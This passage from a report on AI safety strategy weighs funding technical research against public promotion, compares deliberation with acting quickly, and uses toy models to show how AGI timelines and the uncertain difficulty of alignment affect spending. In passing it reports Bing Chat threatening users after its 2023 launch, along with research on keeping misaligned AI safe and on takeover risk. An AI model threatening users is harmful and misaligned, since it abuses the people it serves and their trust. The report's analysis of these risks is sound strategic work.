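Some campaigners have no doubt about premise 6. AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone* calls the two groups' work on public awareness and institutional support "literally the most effective way to spend money right now". The groups pay no salaries and spend their money on advertisements, a chatbot that argues the case for concern, and books for influential people. They report that about 5% of people who see their long Reddit advertisements click on them, compared with a benchmark of 0.2% to 0.6%, and that each click costs 10 to 50 cents. On average, chatbot users rated themselves nearly halfway to having completely changed their minds.

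These figures show that the groups can get attention cheaply, but not that promotion is the best use of the money. At 10 to 50 cents, a click costs roughly 3 to 13 times as much as a view of *Writing Doom*, though a person who clicks on a long post may be more interested. The chatbot users rated their own change of mind, and people who stay to argue with a chatbot and then answer its questions are probably unusually open to persuasion. The groups also say that their side wins when both sides present their arguments, but the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics hardly changed their minds after eight weeks of debate.

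Founders Pledge, which advises donors, makes a narrower argument for promotion. It funded polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions while they were politically vulnerable, on the grounds that defending them would cost far less than rebuilding them. The argument is that a particular sum would do unusual good at a particular time, so it is little help in estimating what another million dollars of general advertising would do.

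People who would fund technical research first can point to Coefficient's grants. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. Coefficient also funds policy work and doesn't argue that research should always come before promotion. But its largest AI safety grant makes the most sense if researchers can still make useful progress before AGI arrives.

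Campos and Schiff trace the disagreement to beliefs about how hard alignment is. Some people expect AI systems to become able to automate much of the safety research, so they favour technical work with advanced models. Others think the problem is far harder and that relying on these models may backfire. They want to pause advanced development until a technical solution is in sight, and in their view promotion can give researchers the time they need.

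A small model shows how this belief can decide the matter. These invented scores give the reduction in risk from an extra million dollars:

| | Research | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is manageable | 3 | 1 |
| Alignment is extremely hard | 0.2 | 2 |

If *h* is the probability that alignment is extremely hard, research is worth 3 − 2.8*h* on average and promotion is worth 1 + *h*. Promotion is worth more when *h* is above about 53%. If research has already received so much money that an extra million does only half as much good, the threshold falls to about 21%, so a donor who thinks alignment is probably manageable could still prefer promotion. Heavy spending on promotion would raise the threshold again.

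Beliefs about timelines matter too, but short timelines can support either side. Coefficient says it is giving faster partly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. A campaigner with the same forecast could answer that research won't be ready by then, so the money should go towards slowing AI down. That answer works only if governments can agree on and enforce a slowdown before researchers can make the next systems safe. If transformative AI were fifteen years away, both research and recruitment would have much longer to produce results.

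## The worry that debating strategy delays the work

Donors who don't know how hard alignment is, or how long they have, may want to keep debating what to fund. People who work on AI risk have long wondered how much time to spend on such debates. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser posted a list of 25 strategy questions in his series *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In question 21 he asked how valuable strategy is compared with "object-level progress", roughly what this report calls direct work. He also asked which interventions to prioritise, how donors could reduce existential risk most per dollar, and how people in other fields answer strategy questions.

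Question 21 is awkward because answering it requires more strategy research, even from someone who thinks the field already does too much. The list had no deadlines, and most of its questions are still open.

### What counts as analysis paralysis

Analysis paralysis is continuing to deliberate when further thought is no longer worth the delay. A group has analysis paralysis if it is still arguing over which of two similar bills to support when the legislative session ends. People often confuse it with three other things.

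Some long deliberations are worth the delay. If a foundation takes six months to decide how to give away $100 million and discovers that one of its largest planned grants would have done harm, it has probably spent the time well. To an outsider, this would look like paralysis, because people are talking and not acting. Deliberation is worthwhile when more thought can be expected to improve the decision enough to justify the delay, and one can in principle estimate this beforehand.

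Deliberately waiting for better information also differs from analysis paralysis, at least when people know what they are waiting for, because they then have a test for when to stop. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind addresses some risks now and defers others until there is more evidence about the relevant AI capabilities. That evidence may show that a worry was unfounded or suggest a better approach. DeepMind expects to foresee the deferred risks in time only if safety research speeds up in parallel. If it doesn't, the company has a reason to stop waiting.

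Finally, some philosophers argue that we can't know the long-run effects of our actions at all, a problem they call cluelessness. Saving a child's life today changes which people will exist centuries from now, and nobody knows whether the total effect will be good. If AI policy is like this, cutting a debate short won't help, because people who act immediately know no more than those who deliberate. Those who complain about paralysis assume that people can at some point know enough to act.

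### Two complaints about talk

People who say there is too much talk in AI safety may mean that arguing over strategy takes time from direct work, or that promotion is itself just talk that people do instead of work. These are separate complaints, and some promoters make the first one themselves.

Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's campaign to brief legislators, is one of them. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), he accuses policy groups of worrying about respectability when they should simply tell legislators about extinction risk. He calls this "self-defeatingly overthinking it". He says that experts warned ControlAI that politicians could not hear about superintelligence or binding regulation, but that 112 British lawmakers supported a campaign about both in little more than a year.

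Some readers replied that the signatures were themselves little more than talk. One counted 35 MPs among the 112, looked up five at random, and found only one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Another contrasted "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, with "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops people from making a lot of money. Alfour answered that he wanted a sequence of public actions, each harder and more important than the last.

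These readers may well be right that signatures achieve little, but their complaint isn't about deliberation, because ControlAI had already chosen a plan and was carrying it out. Whether the plan was useful depends on whether promotion changes beliefs, policy or careers. Alfour's evidence suggests that the experts he consulted misjudged how politicians would react, but it doesn't show that policy groups in general would do better by thinking less.

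### The argument in premises

The complaint about strategy debates can take the form of an argument:

1. Little time is left before AGI.
2. Strategy debates use people who could do direct work.
3. The debates rarely change what anyone does.
4. So people should stop debating sooner than they do.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a debate that changes one decision in fifty could still be worth having if that decision is important enough. The argument also assumes that people can do useful direct work before the debate is over.

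Premise 1 is more plausible now than it was in 2012. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser, who by then led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, estimated when people would make the most important decisions about AI. If that period came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years, so it may have started already. But having little time also makes mistakes harder to correct. If AGI is three years away and it takes two years to discover that a campaign is doing harm, the campaigners have one year left to repair the damage.

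### Policy work "on hold"

Carrick Flynn managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. Writing in a personal capacity, Flynn (2017) argued in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that many areas of concrete policy work were "necessarily on hold" until strategy research advanced. Nobody knew, for instance, whether governments should set up national AI laboratories or make developers strictly liable for accidents. The field first needed what he called disentanglement research, which turns vague, connected problems into questions that other people can study. He said that very few people could do it, and that he had tried and failed.

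His main reason for waiting was that early mistakes are hard to reverse. Campaigners who have just won one law will struggle to get the opposite law passed, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. He thought governments could already fund safety research, commit to the common good and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested joint research projects between governments in fairly neutral countries. Miles Brundage, who commented on a draft, objected that big new projects might leak information and politicise the issue.

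Flynn urged everyone else to build skills and get into influential positions, especially in the American government, so that they could act quickly once the direction was clear. This was deliberate waiting with no end date, and one commenter asked whether it was reasonable to expect the bottleneck to clear at all.

The same commenter thought that the chance to influence some policies might last only one to five years, and suggested starting work and learning from the results. Another warned that delay would let less careful people make the policy and gain influence from it. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and think tanks in Washington were taking an interest. This commenter also thought that early proposals would give critics something to improve, and that people could learn from reversible mistakes with less harm if they made them early. The commenter admitted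 that perhaps nobody knew which mistakes were reversible.

Another reply questioned whether theorists could solve the problem from outside. AI strategy depends on governments and companies, and working in them may be the best way to learn about them. The commenter, who had experience of the medical establishment, thought ten clever outsiders theorising about it would produce nonsense that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. If AI policy is similar, people can do useful work and learn strategy at the same time by taking government jobs. Flynn also recommended such jobs, but mainly as preparation.

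### The years after 2017

Governments acted without waiting for the strategists. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, within the commenter's five years, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, just after they ended. Latecomers could still have some influence. The first draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added some before passing the Act in 2024.

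It remained unclear which goals AI governance should pursue. In 2021 Muehlhauser wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours over the past few years discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. They agreed on very little, including whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the field. This is good evidence for premise 3. In late 2022 *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* still called a lack of strategic clarity a key bottleneck. It asked 229 people about 53 possible goals and received 107 responses.

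By April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Muehlhauser (2023) was ready to name some policies. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* said that much had changed since his 2021 post. His ideas included licences for developing the most advanced models, safety tests by independent auditors, compulsory incident reports and a means of shutting down large computing clusters quickly. He also proposed an exemption from competition law for companies that cooperate on safety. He warned that any of the 12 might prove harmful.

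This was more than five and a half years after Flynn's post. The timing suggests that events did more than debate to settle the matter, and Muehlhauser said many people had been asking him for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI. But none of the ideas was originally his, and experts had begun drafting the details of most of them. They had not waited for agreement on the larger questions, so they had something to offer when politicians became interested, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

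Several ideas on Muehlhauser's list have since entered law or politics. California's SB 53 requires incident reports, British MPs have proposed an emergency shutdown power, and the companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors. Other people could have thought of these measures independently, so the list may have had little influence. The measures still count against Flynn's view that concrete policy work had to wait, since people could develop useful proposals while the strategic questions remained open.

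Flynn's post is now labelled "No longer endorsed" without an explanation, so we can't tell whether he decided the advice had been wrong or was just out of date.

### Who does the debating

Strategy debates don't take many hours from any one person. If Muehlhauser's discussions came to 500 hours over four years, they would have taken up about 7% of a full-time job. The field could have lost much more work from the people who held back. Since about 2015 Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good grants in AI governance, partly because it didn't know which goals would help. But uncertainty caused this delay, and ending the discussions wouldn't have made Muehlhauser less uncertain.

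People who are good at strategy may be poor at the alternatives. Flynn thought disentanglement was a separate aptitude, and someone who has it won't necessarily make a good lobbyist or engineer, so Premise 2 is true only of people who could do both strategy and the alternative work.

Jason Green-Lowe thinks there are many such people in policy research. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), he estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate and says the ratio should be reversed. He had an interest in that conclusion because he ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that drafted model safety legislation for Congress. His count also includes research on particular policies, so it overstates how many people spend their time debating strategy. Strategy makes up a far smaller share of the safety field's recorded events than it did before 2014, so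 premise 2 probably described the field better when Muehlhauser wrote his list.

### Pressure in the other direction

Issa Rice has the opposite worry. In *There is pressure to rush into a technical agenda*, a page on his wiki, Issawiki, he describes feeling pushed to settle strategic questions quickly and start technical research, because everyone else seemed to be doing it already and it had more prestige. When well-known researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about strategy in public, they soon gave up and went back to their own projects. Nobody maintained an up-to-date account of what people in the field believed and how sure they were.

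Rice thinks that probably only one of the competing research agendas will turn out to be useful. If Christiano is right about how to make AI safe, MIRI's work is probably useless, and vice versa. A newcomer who joins the nearest project may therefore spend years on the wrong one. Rice thinks it is reasonable to spend about two years on strategic questions before choosing.

He presents this as his own experience, and says others may feel pressure to talk about strategy all the time. He and Flynn could both be right, because policy people may wait too long while technical researchers hurry. Employers prefer people who can quickly run experiments, which gives newcomers some reason to hurry. But Rice's two years are hard to justify if AGI is close, since someone who expects it in 2028 would finish choosing just as it arrived. Spending one day a week on strategy while doing technical research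 would delay the work less, and might also teach the researcher which questions matter.

### When one consideration reverses the answer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to keep debating even if debate seldom changes anything. In a 2014 talk, he defined a crucial consideration as one that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts if we took it into account. Someone who misses one may be doing harm, rather than just slightly less good than they could have, and working harder would then make matters worse.

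Muehlhauser describes a modest case of this. In 2022 he weakly favoured American subsidies for chip manufacturing and public funding for AI research. A year later he weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because new analyses suggested they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. A campaigner who had acted on his earlier view might soon have been trying to undo the result. His change of mind is also some evidence against premise 3, because analysis persuaded someone who decided where grants should go. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's debates hardly changed anyone's mind.

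Promotion may have needed more of this kind of scrutiny. Flynn wrote in a footnote that thoughtful people had made at least minimally plausible arguments that drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad. If promotion sped up AGI, avoiding that would have been well worth a few more months of debate in 2012. But the two leaders Landau-Taylor remembers questioning in 2013 had apparently noticed that risk without working out how much it mattered, so more time would have helped only if somebody had used it to estimate the effect.

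Bostrom's argument also gives no obvious point at which to stop analysing. Once one consideration has reversed a conclusion, another may reverse it again, and Muehlhauser says more analysis could reverse his view of subsidies. The argument is therefore most useful for large decisions that are hard to undo, such as founding an AI company. A campaigner deciding whether to test an advertisement in two towns can learn more by running the test than by analysing the question further.

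### When governments wait for evidence

Governments have a similar problem, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI can advance faster than scientists gather evidence about its risks. Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If governments wait, a sudden leap in AI capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that policies based on limited evidence might be harmful.

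The 2025 report describes a partial solution, in which a company or government decides in advance what evidence will trigger which safety measures. Other rules require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. Such rules limit how long people can wait, but only if someone enforces them, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew its promise to pause training.

Demands for evidence can also prevent people from getting it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI search assistant, which sometimes threatened users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on their causes, so outside researchers could learn little from the episode. A rule requiring companies to report such incidents would produce evidence, but legislators who insist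 on seeing that evidence first will never pass the rule.

Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. As Casper and colleagues recount, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress used similar language against California's SB 1047. The resemblance is a good reason to check who gains from delay, but it doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong. By 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas the 2024 dispute was largely about harms from AI systems that did not yet exist.

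Casper and colleagues also criticise 17 researchers who wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Even so, their standard leaves room for lighter measures. The two groups may disagree less than they seem to, because Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that help people identify and study the risks. Governments should have a good deal of evidence that certain models are dangerous before banning them, but uncertainty about the danger is a reason to require tests and disclosure.

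California ended up with a law of this lighter kind. When Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science, and he asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), which they wrote in response, discusses the evidence dilemma. Three months after it was published, Newsom signed SB 53, which should produce some of the evidence he had wanted. The state got its law a year later than it would have with SB 1047, and without that bill's liability rules. The year was at least partly useful deliberation if Newsom had real doubts, but if he vetoed the bill mainly because companies opposed it, lack of evidence was partly an excuse.

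Green-Lowe argues that by 2025 uncertainty no longer justified having no AI regulation. He estimates that a strict version of his policies would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. He compares this with a 0.1% chance of avoiding a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion even at $1 million per life. The 0.1% is an assumption that sceptics doubt. If the chance were one in a million, the benefit would be $1 billion, slightly less than one year's costs. His case is stronger for cheap measures such as audits and whistleblower protection, which would be worthwhile even if they reduced the risk by much less.

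Despite his impatience, Green-Lowe gives an example of the kind of mistake Flynn feared. He thinks AI safety advocates were careless to push for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with the support of only one party. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and one commenter believed the order had created lasting Republican opposition to AI safety. Green-Lowe doubted the opposition would last, but he still advises campaigners to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. Finding those sponsors usually takes longer than persuading a friendly president, so he too thinks some delays are worthwhile.

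## How long to deliberate before acting

Even campaigners who complain about delay accept some of it, so they need a way to tell how much is enough. They should stop deliberating once the harm from further delay outweighs how much the information they still expect to gain is likely to improve the decision.

By this measure, information is worth nothing if every possible answer would lead to the same decision. Suppose a foundation would fund training for experienced engineers whether AGI is five or fifteen years away. Then it shouldn't delay the grant to get a better forecast.

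### A worked example

A safety group has two possible programmes and doesn't know which is better. With invented numbers, the right one does 1 unit of good a year until AGI arrives, and the wrong one does 0.2. If the group picks one at once, it is right half the time and can expect 0.6 units a year. If everyone studies the question for two years first, the group does no good during that time, but it then picks correctly 90% of the time and can expect 0.92 units a year. The table gives the total good done before AGI:

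| Years until AGI | Everyone acts at once | Everyone studies first | A tenth study while the rest act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| 5.75 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 4.53 |
| 10 | 6 | 7.36 | 8.44 |

Studying first gives up two years of action at 0.6 units a year, or 1.2 units, and adds 0.32 units to each later year. The group then needs 3.75 years of better action to make up the loss, so studying first beats acting at once only if AGI is more than 5.75 years away.

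The group does better still if a tenth of its people study the question while the others act on their best guess. With three years left, the others do 1.08 units of good in the first two years, and everyone together does 0.92 in the third. This assumes that the small team learns as much as the whole group would. That may be roughly true if the question mostly takes careful thought, since ten people can rarely think a problem through ten times as fast as one. It is less likely if the answer depends on interviewing hundreds of legislators or testing a message in dozens of towns. If the team learns nothing, the total drops to 1.68, slightly less than the 1.8 from everyone acting at once. Assigning the team to study does more good than acting at once only if the group then chooses correctly more than 65% of the time.

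Deliberating first is also better only if changing programmes doesn't interrupt work for long. The team will recommend a change about half the time, and if each change stops work for six months, the expected total with three years left falls from 2.0 to 1.77, which makes acting at once marginally better.

The group could also study for less than two years. Suppose the first year raises the chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 80%, and the second raises it only to 90%. With ten years left, the group gets 7.56 units if everyone stops studying after one year and 7.36 if everyone stops after two. A second year of study increases the total only if AGI is more than 12.5 years away.

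The possibility of harm justifies more study. If the wrong programme does 0.5 units of damage a year, acting at once yields an average net benefit of only 0.25 units a year. Even with only three years left, studying for two years first yields a larger total benefit, 0.85 units compared with 0.75. A group that fears its campaign might speed up AGI therefore has more reason to study the question than a group choosing between two harmless training courses.

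### What to do early and what to leave

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered a similar problem on a timescale of several decades. He gave one main reason to put work off, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to prevent it. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that a different risk was more important, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

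Ord also gave reasons to do some kinds of work early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by changing course sooner. People who acquire skills and political influence early, which he called self-improvement, can use them for longer. Growth can compound, and he thought an extra hour of early movement-building could very well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that one stage must be complete before the next can begin.

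Strategy research counts as course setting, and much promotion counts as growth. Ord listed advocates and political influence among the resources worth building early, because people can later direct them to whatever proves most important. He made exceptions for some early research, such as work to find out whether a risk was credible or to make the subject respectable among academics.

The argument depended heavily on how much time was left. Ord used a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among the leading AI researchers surveyed, the median was 2050. He therefore thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away.

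Shorter timelines greatly weaken the case for growing the field. For one hour spent in 2014 to lead to a hundred hours of work by 2040, that work would have to grow by about 19% a year. At that rate, one hour becomes about six after ten years, but only 1.7 after three. Even 1.7 may be too high now, because the field already has more recruits than it can supervise.

Nearsightedness also becomes less of a problem as AGI gets closer, since researchers can study systems that resemble the ones they worry about. Both changes favour direct work. Serial depth makes some direct work urgent, because a project with five year-long stages that must be done in order can't finish in three years, however many people join. Ord was least certain about serial depth, and the business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

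### How much time is left

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post).

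These forecasts are about different kinds of AI. Lifland and colleagues mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The institute asked about AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Ord means AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. An automated AI researcher could exist for some time before it met either of Ord's criteria, though that probably doesn't explain a gap of more than twenty years.

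The earliest forecast also changed abruptly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter, and the earliest of their forecasts gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. That forecast moved to 2027 after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

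There is some reason to expect AGI sooner than the expert panel does. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that most had underestimated progress, especially those of superforecasters. Heads of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress than occurred, so his results don't support adopting the earliest predicted date.

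### Planning for more than one date

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that informed people disagree so much about AI timelines that nobody should plan for a single date. He estimates an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now. He doesn't think people can wait for the forecasts to converge, because they probably won't until AGI is almost here, and by then only blunt and hurried responses would be possible.

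In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord illustrates this with a town near a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, others in ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it only plans an evacuation, it could waste ten years it could have used to build the earthworks.

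Ord applies the same reasoning to work that takes years to pay off, such as writing a book, founding an organisation or starting a research field. He thinks a book needs about five years to have much effect and sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the book loses about a fifth of its expected value. In the interview he says a five-year project might lose half, which would still be acceptable if it could otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good as the alternatives.

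Under his test, a project with a 20% chance of finishing too late must do at least 1.25 times as much good, if finished in time, as a quick alternative. At 50% it must do twice as much, and at 90% ten times as much. Someone who accepts the November forecast might well put the chance near 90% for a five-year project. A few exceptional projects could still pass, but an ordinary book on AI risk probably wouldn't.

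In Ord's view, individuals can prepare for different dates as long as the safety community checks that somebody is covering each plausible period. Someone who can do useful work this year should do it, and someone with a rare chance to reach a senior government job in ten years shouldn't give it up. Slow work such as student outreach still has a place, though it should get less of the field's effort than if AGI were certainly decades away.

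Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also thought work aimed at short timelines would do more good if AGI did arrive soon, because the danger would be greater, fewer people would be preparing for it, and the world would still resemble the one they had planned for. He expected this work to remain useful if AGI came later, more so than work aimed at long timelines would if AGI came early.

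Another reader doubted that acting on short timelines does so little harm if the timelines are wrong. The reader pointed out that AI companies also say powerful AI is coming soon, and use that to justify building it first. A third reader thought short timelines were a reason to work less on alignment and more on delaying powerful AI.

The worked example can show where Ord and Greenblatt differ. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AGI is three years away and a 40% chance that it is fifteen. The median is three years, which on its own would favour acting at once. But studying first yields an average of 5.3 units across the two cases, compared with 4.7 for acting at once, because studying first does so much better if AGI is fifteen years away. Now suppose work counts for three times as much in the three-year case, as Greenblatt might say. Acting at once then wins, by 6.8 to 6.4. Two people with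 identical timelines can therefore disagree about whether to study first, because one gives more weight to work done in the three-year case.

How much more important short timelines are probably depends on who is acting. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, because slower progress would give institutions more time to respond. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would achieve that larger reduction, so they should focus on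 short timelines. Donors may do more good over about ten years, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in one or two.

According to the note, outreach to school and university students is also worth much less if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. The same is true of supporting junior politicians, who need years to reach more powerful posts. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if automation comes by 2027. Campaigners who expect AGI soon would therefore do better to brief people who already hold power than to persuade those who may hold it later.

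Uncertain timelines also affect what promoters should say. Ord warns that if someone names a year and it passes without incident, people may dismiss the whole community that raised the alarm. He suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That is less memorable than a single date, and one reader said most of his friends found even a range vague. But if a campaign predicted AGI in 2027 and was wrong, people could find the next warning harder to believe.

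### When to spend the money

Donors face a slightly different choice because money, unlike hours of work, can be saved. If they spend now, more research will be ready if AGI comes early, but if they invest first, they can pay for more work later. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a model to find the best spending schedule.

They imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influence over how people develop AI, or let the money grow. Influence includes personal connections and new policies, so it covers much of what promotion tries to achieve. Research and influence together determine preparedness, or how ready the world would be if AGI arrived at that moment. The funder tries to maximise

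**U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt**

Here *p(t)* is the probability that AGI arrives at time *t*, and *Q(t)* is the probability that it goes well if it does. The last factor, with *d* set at 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that could make the work useless. *Q* rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparedness helps a great deal in the middle of the curve and little at either end.

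The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030, depending on the median date for AGI and how hard it is to make AGI go well:

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places for the last two hard cases. They estimated that the AI safety community was spending at most 3% of its money a year. Even their slowest spending schedules were faster than that, and most schedules divided the money about equally between research and influence.

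The hard cases vary most because of the S-shaped curve. If AGI is close and the problem is hard, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve in time. If AGI is decades away, a little early spending achieves almost nothing, so it is better to save until there is enough money to make a difference.

The model also allows for a "fire alarm", a moment when everyone learns exactly when AGI will arrive. A funder that can spend a tenth of its money in the six months after such an alarm does 36% better, by the model's measure, than one that gets no warning. This is a reason to plan emergency spending before an alarm. The November forecast isn't such an alarm, since the forecasters could easily be wrong about the year.

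These results depend on about 40 inputs. Tristan Cook chose most of their values himself and says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more. Of the $32.3 billion he counted in the effective altruism movement, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. Without that fortune, the movement's money had grown by about 6% or 7% a year since 2015, rather than 21%. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate in the model, but at 5% a year the best rate still exceeded what donors were spending.

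The model also assumes that spending can neither delay AGI nor speed it up, and these two assumptions matter more for promotion. The first leaves out the main aim of campaigns for a pause. On the second, Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that spending might draw attention to AI and attract more investment. They expected neither omission to change their results much for short timelines. After a year in which companies have delayed training runs and governments have discussed treaties, leaving out delay looks more serious than it did in 2022. Someone who thinks a campaign could delay AGI by a year would have to add that benefit separately.

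*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (also posted as *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*) found a much lower best spending rate, which never exceeded 5% a year even with an aggressive timeline. Donors in its model have another reason to save because they also value the good that any remaining money could do after AGI arrives, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about whether AGI goes well. Donors who think money will be of little use after a catastrophe, or after a great success, should give more weight to the higher rates. But the gap between 5% and 35% is a good reason not to treat either figure as precise.

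### Rules for stopping

People can't calculate the value of most strategy debates, but they can set a deadline for each decision. A funder considering a publicity campaign might allow ten weeks, write down which findings would change its mind, and agree to go ahead with a small version if none turns up. If it can't name any such finding, it has no reason to wait. The deadline should be shorter when AGI seems close and longer when the wrong choice could do serious damage.

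A small strategy team can keep working while everyone else does direct work. It should include people who are good at this kind of research, and someone needs the authority to redirect the others when the team finds something. Reporting early also helps. In the example with three years left, a team that finishes in one year instead of two raises the total from 2.0 to 2.38 units, because the group can act on the answer for two years.

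Groups should begin with steps they can reverse. Carrick Flynn argued for waiting because early mistakes in policy are hard to undo. That is a good argument against rushing into a treaty or founding an AI company, but a poor one against a six-month grant. A campaign group could test its advertisements in a few towns before deciding whether to buy time on national television.
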